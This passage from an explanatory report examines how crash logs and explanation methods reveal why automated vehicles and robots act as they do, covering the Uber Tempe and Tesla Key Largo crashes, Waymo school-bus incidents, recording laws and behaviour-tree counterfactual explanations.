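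### How far investigators could check the log

The NTSB depended on Uber for nearly all of this information. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what Uber provided as a "data summary" of relevant events, while the final report calls it a comprehensive dataset. Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor data at the investigators' request. The group that examined the controller consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. Uber cooperated, which manufacturers do not always do after a crash.

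Investigators could check Uber's logs against one independent source, the Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which had recorded the seconds around the impact. The modules' data on the car's motion agreed with Uber's, which confirms the speeds in the table, but they did not record labels or predicted paths.

The table also omits the rules needed to interpret it. A log can show the label changing from "vehicle" to "other" and the predicted path changing to "stationary", but somebody who knows the software has to explain that the first change caused the second, and why Uber suppressed braking. According to a footnote, path prediction relied on many more factors than the table lists.

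The log also does not explain the labels. According to the NTSB, the controller never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. This may well be right, but it describes the design, and the table does not show why the lidar data produced "vehicle" at one moment and "bicycle" at another.

Uber itself ran a simulation that came close to a counterfactual test and reported the result to the NTSB. It fed the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. The new version labelled the woman correctly about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before that time. But the new version contained all of Uber's changes, including some that the NTSB does not describe. Because it also got the label right,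 the test could not show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough on its own. A better test would have replayed the same data through the old software with only the tracking history rule changed.

The video also needed careful interpretation. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the forward-facing recordings suggested. The woman becomes visible in those recordings only about two seconds before impact, which on its own might suggest that nobody could have avoided her.

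### Why the official cause was the operator

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the controller, because her phone distracted her. The log shows the software errors that led the car to drive on rather than brake, but the NTSB had to explain why a pedestrian died during a test whose safety plan relied on a human to step in.

The most useful records for that question were those of the operator. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and kept looking down for about five seconds. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information from the controller. But the tablet's log showed she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash, and phone records showed she was streaming a television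 programme. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her less hard.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for contributing to the crash. The company had assessed risks poorly, rarely checked what its operators were doing although it had the recordings to do so, and failed to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB listed the controller's inability to classify the woman or predict her path among the risks that Uber had managed inadequately. It also named the woman's decision to cross there, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

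The Tempe crash probably had several root causes, and no one can tell from a log which of them should be called *the* cause. Uber's simulation suggests that better software would have prevented the crash, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator might have too.

### A Waymo passes a school bus in Austin

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board, but a car can send a question to a remote worker. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

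The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, the worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Another vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

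This exchange is a readable message of the same kind as Uber's labels, and it explains why the car set off again rather than waiting. If the answer had been "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed where it was, although the NTSB has not reported testing this. The NTSB's account names no probable cause, despite the headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The account does not describe what the worker could see on the screen, or why a car that had already stopped needed to send the question. It also has no equivalent of the Tempe table, so readers cannot tell how the car had classified the lights and stop arms.

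In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, Waymo had given a different explanation for earlier incidents. Its cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. This change to a different part of the software made the old feature dangerous, because a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

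Waymo linked 12 police or school-district citations between 25 September and 14 November to this fault, and finished updating its cars on 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. But *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 documented incidents in Austin alone by 24 November. Unless some of these incidents drew no citation, at least seven had a cause that the recall report does not cover. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed the update was sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The January incident happened eight weeks after the update.

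The remote worker's answer therefore explains one restart at most, and cannot be assumed to explain the others, including a second incident in Austin two days later, which involved a bus for children with special needs. Recognising the lights may have been part of the difficulty. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a statement in which Waymo mentions collecting data with the Austin school district on "various light patterns and conditions". Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, suggests another possibility in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. A stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post, and he expects systems that rely on end-to-end learning to struggle with rare rules like this. But he stresses that he does not know whether this was the root cause.

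NHTSA has asked Waymo for evidence that could show whether a car missed the flashing lights, misjudged what the bus would do or followed bad advice from remote assistance. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demands video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also demands video of any remote assistance and a brief explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. If the car's behaviour is still unclear, Waymo must add views of what its perception and planning software was doing.

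By early December 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause. In November, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it identified took place after the update. The inquiry will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and a citation also requires someone to detect the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta relied on bystanders.

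## Who holds the log: the Tesla crash at Key Largo and the laws on recording

After the crash in Tempe, Uber gave investigators its data. When a Tesla killed a woman in Key Largo, Florida, a year later, Tesla received a detailed record of the crash the same night, but her family did not see it for five and a half years.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers the car within its lane and adjusts its speed but requires the driver to watch the road at all times. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100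 km/h). He then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

### Where the data went

When one of its cars crashes, Tesla normally receives a "snapshot", a package of data from the computer that runs Autopilot. Tesla can use it to make an augmented video showing what the car's systems detected, processed and commanded before the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the car compresses the package and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack it and spread the files across a storage system. Staff can then find the files using the ID of the car's Autopilot computer or the ID of the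 trip.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the Key Largo snapshot immediately after the crash, and that Tesla's servers sent back a confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, or marked it for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Unlinking a file usually frees the space without erasing the contents, so the data survive until the computer writes something else over them.

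About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the visit. One computer ran the car's central screen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. A technician copied data from the screen's computer onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the Autopilot computer could start a software update and so put the snapshot at risk.

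Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued in August 2022. From May 2023 their lawyers asked for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no more log data to hand over.

That August the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which still had them after five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, strongly objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for him to examine the data. In October 2024 he opened a forensic copy of the computer's memory on his laptop. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, still marked for deletion, and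 confirmation that Tesla had received it.

### What the recovered data showed

The hacker used the snapshot to make an augmented video, which the plaintiffs played to the jury. The car's other log data included two minutes of radar readings. The table combines both with facts from the court's orders. It assumes the car held a steady 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second.

| Distance to impact | Time to impact | Event |
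|---|---|---|
| More than 350 feet | More than 3.8 seconds | Radar detects the stationary Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a vehicle |
| About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds | Autopilot switches itself off and displays a visual alert |
| About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian |

The car also detected the stop sign, the stop line and the end of the drivable road. It gave no audible warning of any of them and never applied its emergency brakes. In the video, its planned path runs straight through the Tahoe.

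The distances matter because they determine what braking could have achieved. At 62 mph (27.7 m/s), a car that brakes firmly at 7 m/s² needs

(27.7 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 7 m/s²) ≈ 55 m, or 180 feet

to stop. If the car had braked when the plaintiffs say the radar detected the Tahoe, it could have stopped with room to spare. If it had braked at 170 feet, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 15 mph, or about 34 mph if the brakes had taken half a second to respond. But a radar echo only shows that something is there. The car also has to work out whether the object is in its way.

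Tesla (2025) gave one explanation for why the car did not brake. In a motion filed after the trial, it stated that it had designed automatic emergency braking only for objects in line with the car and in its lane. The Tahoe was off the road, so by this account the car detected it and ignored it as designed. Another possible explanation is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the pedal. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing it had also disabled emergency braking. Moore never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

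The snapshot cannot settle this, because either explanation would leave the same record of a detected vehicle and no brake command. An engineer could learn more by replaying the data through the original software with the accelerator released. If the software still issued no brake command, the pedal alone would not explain the failure. The car also recorded no reason for Autopilot switching itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

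At trial, Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that the video showed how much time McGee would have had to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, for the plaintiffs, argued that it showed the car failing to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both could be right, since an attentive driver and a better warning might each have prevented the crash.

Older records also supported both sides. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had logged 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his last drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. These records are strong evidence of his carelessness, but they also show that Tesla had recorded his misuse of Autopilot for months without seriously restricting his access to it.

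### Lost or hidden

Tesla says it searched under both IDs, found no entry for McGee's snapshot and made an honest mistake. Smith called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and told jurors that Tesla would never have thought of hiding evidence that helped its case. In its motion, Tesla adds that the plaintiffs' own experts found the relevant data intact.

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had received and indexed the snapshot, that somebody at the company had tried to delete it, and that Tesla had talked the police investigator out of asking for it. A software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. This might explain why the search failed, but not who deleted the copy or why. The testimony is also hard to reconcile with the court's finding that the snapshot had been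 on Tesla's servers all along. One guess is that somebody deleted the index entry and left the files.

In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the evidence did not show that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data, but she called its failure to find the data negligent. The plaintiffs had asked her to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective. She refused, partly because they now had all the data and the trial was three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay what they had spent on obtaining and analysing the snapshot.

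If the Highway Patrol had thrown away the computers, or an update had overwritten the snapshot, the plaintiffs might never have been able to prove that Tesla had received it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data and that he could not recover such a snapshot today.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes a third. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides Tesla's share into $19.5 million for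 Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so it owes about $243 million in total.

The verdict does not establish why the car failed to brake. The plaintiffs argued that the Model S should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored them with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla complains that nobody can tell which of these arguments the jury accepted.

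It is also unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla says this turned the jury against it. In its motion, Tesla quotes Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

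In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have made a car more likely to brake for hazards that were not there, and therefore to be hit from behind. Uber gave a similar reason for its one-second pause. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling seems to have followed.

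### Four laws on recording

Bloom penalised Tesla under the general rules on handing over evidence in a lawsuit, which don't cover what a car must record. The United States also has rules for event data recorders, the crash recorders in most modern cars. In 2019 those rules covered data such as speed, braking and accelerator use in the five seconds before a crash, but not what a driver-assistance system had detected.

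Lawmakers and regulators elsewhere have since written rules specifically for automated machines:

| Rule | What the machine must record | How long the data last | Who may read them | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use | At least six months, under Articles 19 and 26 | The companies that control the logs; authorities on a reasoned request | Originally from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system |
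| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, Annex III | Data on safety-related decisions; software versions and interventions | One year for decisions; five years for software versions and interventions | National authorities on a reasoned request, to check compliance | From 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Switching on and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and serious failures | No fixed period; new entries overwrite the oldest | Depends on national law | Since January 2021, in countries that apply it |
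| China's GB 44497-2024 | Similar events, plus a continuous record around a collision | Depends on a minimum number of stored events | Covers how to read the data, not who has a right to them | From January 2026 for new models |

The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. These systems include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Article 12 sets a minimum list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, so manufacturers of other systems have a good deal of freedom. The Act leaves cars to separate EU vehicle rules.

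Under the 2024 text, the duty was to begin in August 2026 for sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers may therefore have to comply later than the original text states.

The Machinery Regulation covers factory arms and mobile warehouse robots, but not ordinary cars. It requires records of decisions only for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. This phrase clearly covers a robot that keeps learning while in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose neural network stopped learning before the robot was sold.

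UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver attends to something else. The Chinese standard also applies to automated driving rather than driver assistance. Under the UN rules, the software version must be identifiable, and each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second. A second is a long interval in a crash, since McGee's car travelled 91 feet in that time and Uber's software in Tempe sometimes changed its label for the pedestrian several times.

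### What these laws would have changed in Key Largo

None of the four would have covered McGee's car. Even if they had, a duty to record would have made little difference, because Tesla's snapshot already held more detail than the UN rules require. The plaintiffs needed Tesla to keep, find and hand over the data.

A minimum retention period of six months or one year would have been too short to help the family. It would have ended in October 2019 or April 2020, but they sued in April 2021 and first asked for the data in May 2023. Riso, however, visited the service centre only two months after the crash. If the law had required Tesla to keep the snapshot and give it to the authorities on request, he could have had it that summer, provided he knew it existed and asked for it.

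A better rule for lawsuits would require a company to preserve all data from a serious crash until investigations and legal claims are over. The draft standard for ethical black boxes has no such rule either. Article 73 of the AI Act has a related safeguard. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later inquiries into the cause. A similar rule for cars could have discouraged anyone from switching on the Autopilot computer before an expert had copied its memory.

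The EU rules give authorities access to logs but do not give injured people a direct right to them. The Machinery Regulation is especially narrow, since it requires companies to keep data "exclusively" to show that a machine complies with the regulation. Someone hurt by a warehouse robot would have to rely on an inspector or a court to get the logs.

UN Regulation 157 would have helped Riso most in practice. It requires manufacturers to make the data readable through a standard connection, protect them against tampering and make sure they survive a crash. He could have read the record without a Tesla technician, if national law allowed it. But he would have found only a list of events, with no video and no planned path through the Tahoe. He might have learned more from the Chinese standard's continuous record, because it covers the car's surroundings as well as its motion and the state of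 the driving system.

### Events and reasons

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events, but not of the reasons for them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company or authority uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. It is meant for cases such as a rejected job application, and the explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision. Article 86 would not oblige a manufacturer to explain why a robot failed to stop.

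UN Regulation 157 requires reasons for some events. When the system asks the driver to take over, for instance, the record must give the cause from a list that includes planned events, unplanned events and system failures. A similar rule for Autopilot would probably have forced Tesla to record a cause when Autopilot switched itself off in Key Largo. However, an entry such as "system failure" would have given investigators only the category of the cause. And because the car never began an emergency manoeuvre, the log would have had no entry explaining why it did not brake.

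The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring reasons, because it refers to data on the "safety-related decision-making process". But it does not define those data, so the manufacturer of a robot that runs on a neural network might store only the sensor inputs and resulting commands, and argue that these qualify.

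## Behaviour trees that answer "why" and "what if"

A behaviour tree is a branching diagram of conditions and actions that a robot checks repeatedly to choose what to do next. The log of a robot that runs on a behaviour tree can show which conditions the robot checked and what each check led to, as well as sensor inputs and commands. Game developers used behaviour trees to control computer characters before roboticists adopted them. They are now among the most common ways to coordinate a robot's skills, such as driving and gripping.

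### How a tree runs

Suppose the delivery robot needs to take a lift. It has no arm, so it has to find a person, approach them and ask them to press the button. If that fails, it messages reception. Its tree could look like this:

- Fallback: Get the button pressed
  - Sequence: Get help in person
    - Fallback: Find a person
      - Condition: Person in view?
      - Action: Look around
    - Condition: Path clear?
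    - Action: Approach
    - Action: Ask for help
  - Action: Message reception

Each line is a node. The conditions and actions are the tree's leaves, and the sequences and fallbacks above them determine which leaves run. Several times a second, the program sends a signal called a tick down from the top. Every node that receives it returns success, failure, or running if it has not finished. A condition normally returns only success or failure.

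A sequence ticks its children in order, moves on only when a child succeeds, and succeeds if they all do. A fallback moves on only when a child fails, and succeeds as soon as one succeeds. If a child returns running, both kinds of node stop there and return running too.

Here are three ticks from a run in which the robot fails to get help in person. A dash means the leaf received no tick.

| Tick | Person in view? | Look around | Path clear? | Approach | Ask for help | Message reception |
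|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Running | – | – | – | – |
| 20 | Success | – | Success | Running | – | – |
| 50 | Success | – | Failure | – | – | Success |

At tick 1 nobody is in view, so the robot turns on the spot to look around. By tick 20 it has seen a visitor at the far end of the corridor and is driving towards her. Just before tick 50, somebody leaves a trolley across the corridor. "Path clear?" now fails, so the sequence fails before it reaches "Approach", and the robot stops. The fallback at the top then tries its second child, and the robot messages reception.

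The tree as a whole returns success at tick 50, because the message went out. An engineer who logged only that result would not know that the robot had given up on the visitor.

### Earlier ways to ask a robot why

The visitor might ask, "Why did you message reception instead of coming over to me?" Researchers had built systems that could answer parts of this question.

In *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) generated explanations from behaviour trees, and believed they were the first to do so. Their robot, a wheeled, one-armed Fetch, collected screws and gears for a gearbox kit. The program answered "What are you doing?" with the name of the running node. To answer "Why are you doing this?", it climbed the tree to the nearest node with a different name, skipping nodes that only repeat or modify another node's result.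 Asked why at tick 20, the lift robot would say that it was approaching to get help in person. Asked what went wrong at tick 50, it would say that it could not get the button pressed because "Path clear?" had failed.

These answers come directly from the tree, but they are no better than the names the programmer chose. Marfil and colleagues place the system on the intervention rung of the ladder of causation, below counterfactuals. Han and colleagues tested it on three parts of the gearbox task and a simulated taxi, but did not run a user study. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) later compared explaining failures after they happen with using "assumption checkers" to explain them in advance. People found the advance explanations more understandable and timely, which is evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful.

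In *The "why did you do that?" button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) worked with robots programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans instead of a behaviour tree. Their program recorded events such as a new belief or the choice of a plan, and answered questions by working backwards through the record. It explained an action by naming the plan that contained it, and explained the choice of plan by listing the beliefs that led to it. The user could click on a belief to ask where it came from. A dictionary written for each application translated the code into English.

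Koeman and colleagues tried the button on a robot that lifts rubble and on a prototype program for flying a drone between the legs of an oil rig. The drone program's developers said the explanations would be useful to its users, but there was no formal evaluation. The button could not answer why-not questions, so the visitor could have learned why the robot messaged reception but not why it didn't come over.

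### From a tree to a counterfactual

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a method for answering questions of the form "Why A and not B?". The method needs a log of the result of every node that ran and every change in the state variables, which describe the robot and its surroundings.

The method begins by turning the tree into a causal model. This consists of variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which others, and a rule for calculating each variable from those that point to it. Every node i has a variable E<sub>i</sub>, which is true if the node ran, and a variable r<sub>i</sub> for its result. A node that did not run has the result "invalid". Each action also has a variable d<sub>i</sub> for its decision, because one action node may choose between several options. The lift tree has nine nodes,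 four of which are actions, so it produces

2 × 9 + 4 = 22 variables

The program can work out the arrows between these variables from the tree alone. The first child of a sequence or fallback runs whenever its parent runs. Whether a later child runs depends on the result of the child just before it. For example:

E<sub>approach</sub> is true only if r<sub>path clear?</sub> = success

E<sub>message reception</sub> is true only if r<sub>get help in person</sub> = failure

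An engineer has to supply the rest. For each leaf, she lists the state variables it reads, the ones it can change and the actions it can choose. She also provides a model of how the state variables affect each other. For example, "Path clear?" reads whether the path is clear, which depends on whether a trolley is across the corridor. If a variable can change during a tick, the model includes separate copies for before and after, so its arrows never form a loop.

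The visitor's question then becomes a query:

why(E<sub>approach</sub> = false at tick 50, E<sub>approach</sub> = true)

The first part is the fact and the second is the foil. They must concern the same variable or set of variables, and they cannot both be true. The query can leave out the message to reception, because the robot sends it only after failing to get help in person.

To answer the query, the program restores the logged values for that moment and ignores any variable that cannot affect E<sub>approach</sub>. It then changes the remaining variables one at a time. For each change, it sets the variable to a new value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. To find what a leaf would have returned, it runs the leaf's own code with the new inputs. If no single change produces the foil, the program tries pairs and then larger groups,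 up to a set limit. It stops at the smallest number of changes that works and returns every solution of that size.

For the lift robot, the search would include these changes:

| Forced change | What would follow | Would "Approach" run? |
|---|---|---|
| No person in view | The robot looks around and does not check the path | No |
| "Find a person" fails | The sequence stops there | No |
| "Path clear?" succeeds | The sequence moves on | Yes |
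| The path is clear | "Path clear?" succeeds | Yes |
| No trolley across the corridor | The path is clear, so "Path clear?" succeeds | Yes |

Three changes work, so the program returns three explanations. The one about the trolley is the most useful to the visitor. It can be worded as "I did not come over because there was a trolley across the corridor. If it had not been there, I would have kept coming towards you."

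This counterfactual covers only tick 50, so it does not show that the robot would have reached the visitor or that she would have pressed the button. Follow-up questions can go back through earlier ticks, because each variable starts a tick with the value it had at the end of the previous one. But they cannot reveal who left the trolley there if the model contains nothing about who moves trolleys.

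### Testing the search

Love and colleagues tested the method's faithfulness in simulation by planting a known cause and checking whether the search found it. They ran a tree, changed one state variable and ran it again. If the robot behaved differently, they had the program explain the first difference. The program passed if its explanations included the variable they had changed.

The evaluation began with 450 random combinations of a state model and a behaviour tree with two, four or eight leaves. In 1,113 of 1,800 comparisons, the change made no difference to the robot's behaviour, so there was nothing to explain. In the other 687, the program found the planted cause every time, in at most 0.4 seconds.

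Love and colleagues then simulated a robot that runs a memory exercise. The robot shows a user a sequence of symbols, the user tries to repeat it, and the robot decides whether to continue, repeat the sequence or stop. The tree had 33 nodes and used 26 state variables, which produced a causal model with 177 variables. They replaced a typical simulated user with one who was extremely frustrated, or who had no attention, no memory or very slow reactions, and ran each version 50 times. The robot behaved differently in 196 of the 200 comparisons, and the program again found the cause every time, in half a second on average.

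These perfect scores are less impressive than they sound, because the planted cause was always a single variable and the search individually tries every variable that could have affected the outcome. It should succeed unless the code has a bug or the program divides a continuous variable too coarsely. The causal models also matched the rules of the simulations, so the tests could not show what happens when an engineer gets the model wrong. The planted cause could also be anywhere in the list of explanations, which in the memory exercise had about ten entries on average and as many as 37. Love and colleagues accept that the program needs a way to pick out the relevant ones.

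For comparison, Love and colleagues gave two language models a description of the memory exercise, the tree and the state model, along with the full log. The models found the planted cause in 6% to 53% of their explanations, depending on the model and the instructions. In 188 of 190 runs with the simpler instructions, the smaller model named a variable that did not exist. Both models are small and about two years old, so current ones would probably do much better. But the search would still have an advantage, because it checks every explanation against the causal model before returning it. The researchers suggest combining the search with a language model that translates the user's question into a query and the result back into ordinary language.

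### What the tree cannot explain

The lift robot's explanation is faithful to the tree, because the result of "Path clear?" determined whether "Approach" ran. But it covers only the leaves and the variables an engineer has listed for them. If "Person in view?" uses a neural network that mistakes a coat for a person, as the delivery robot's detector did in the doorway, the tree can show only that the check detected a person. If "Approach" were a learned skill and the robot veered into a wall, the tree might record only a failure. To find out more, an engineer would have to analyse the network.

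The tree also doesn't show why it was designed the way it was. The visitor might ask why the robot did not wait for somebody to move the trolley. The tree has no branch for waiting, but only the designer knows whether that was deliberate or an oversight. Investigators in Tempe likewise needed Uber to explain its one-second pause in braking.

The designer may not have a clear reason either. For *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who work with robots and spent three months helping a carmaker's team adopt behaviour trees. About two thirds of the respondents did not use a planning algorithm to create or rearrange their trees. The carmaker's team ordered the nodes by their own judgement and were not sure it was the best order.

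Errors in the engineer's model are more dangerous, because they can produce a false counterfactual that looks like a true one. Suppose the trolley stood against the wall with plenty of room to pass, and a closed glass door blocked the robot. If the model contains trolleys but not doors, and treats any trolley as an obstruction, the robot will still report that it would have kept coming without the trolley. The engineer could not spot the mistake from the log, which would show both a trolley and a blocked path. The explanation that "Path clear?" failed would still be right, because it depends only on the tree. An engineer should therefore trust explanations about nodes more than explanations about the world, and check explanations about the world by moving the trolley and running the robot again.

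If the engineer forgets to list a variable that a leaf reads, the search may skip that variable, and the explanations may omit the true cause. She could avoid this by assuming that every leaf reads and changes every variable, but the search would then take much longer.

Love and colleagues think their biggest limitation is probably another assumption, that the same inputs always produce the same result. A real robot's gripper may hold a cup on one attempt and drop it on the next. Rerunning a leaf is also harder outside a simulator. A program can recheck a condition with different numbers, but it cannot rerun "Ask for help" without a person to ask, so an engineer would have to write a simulated version.

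The method also covers only sequences and fallbacks. Many trees contain other control nodes, such as one that retries a failed action. Han's gearbox tree uses such nodes, so the method would have to be extended to explain that robot. Love and colleagues did not test the method on a physical robot or with real users, although a home robot described in the next section uses it for one of its skills.

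### Trees too large to read

An engineer can take in the nine nodes of the lift tree at a glance. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) examined 75 trees from 25 open-source projects and reports an average of 26 nodes and a depth of five levels, with a few much larger trees pulling the average up. It found no research that establishes the best size, and offers only the impression that trees of moderate size with moderate branching are easy to follow.

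In *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021) call a control architecture readable if its visual structure corresponds closely to the behaviour it produces. A tree with a thousand nodes could meet this definition and still be too large for anyone to read.

In the survey by Ghzouli and colleagues, 79% of those who answered agreed that behaviour trees make a robot's decision logic easier to read and understand. Only 48% agreed that the trees cope well as projects become more complex, while 19% disagreed and the rest were neutral. One respondent found large trees intimidating, especially very detailed ones, and pointed out that somebody working deep in one branch still has to watch for conditions in distant parts of the tree that could interrupt it. In the lift tree, "Path clear?" is next to the action it interrupts, but in a large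 tree the two could be several screens apart.

These are opinions, mostly from people who already use behaviour trees and may favour them. The carmaker's team found their tree easier to understand than their previous software but did not try trees of different sizes. Neither the team nor the survey measured how many mistakes people make when reading a large tree.

Software can reduce the amount that people need to read. In Han's gearbox task, the branch for picking up a screw went down eight levels. The program simplified it by leaving out retry nodes and nodes that repeated the name of a child, and sorted what remained into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. A counterfactual search goes further, since the user need not look at the tree at all. But larger trees also make the search harder. With 177 variables, as in the memory exercise, there are

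177 × 176 ÷ 2 = 15,576

possible pairs, and most pairs can change in more than one way. The search in that exercise never had to try more than 545 changes because one was always enough. A failure with two joint causes could take far longer to explain.

Designers can also keep a tree small by putting more of the robot's behaviour into each leaf. Several respondents said that trees scale poorly when they spell out low-level tasks, and others recommended dividing large trees into reusable subtrees. A tree with a single leaf called "Fetch the parcel" would be easy to read but would explain almost nothing, because it wouldn't show how the robot fetches the parcel.

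## A home robot with a separate explainer for each module

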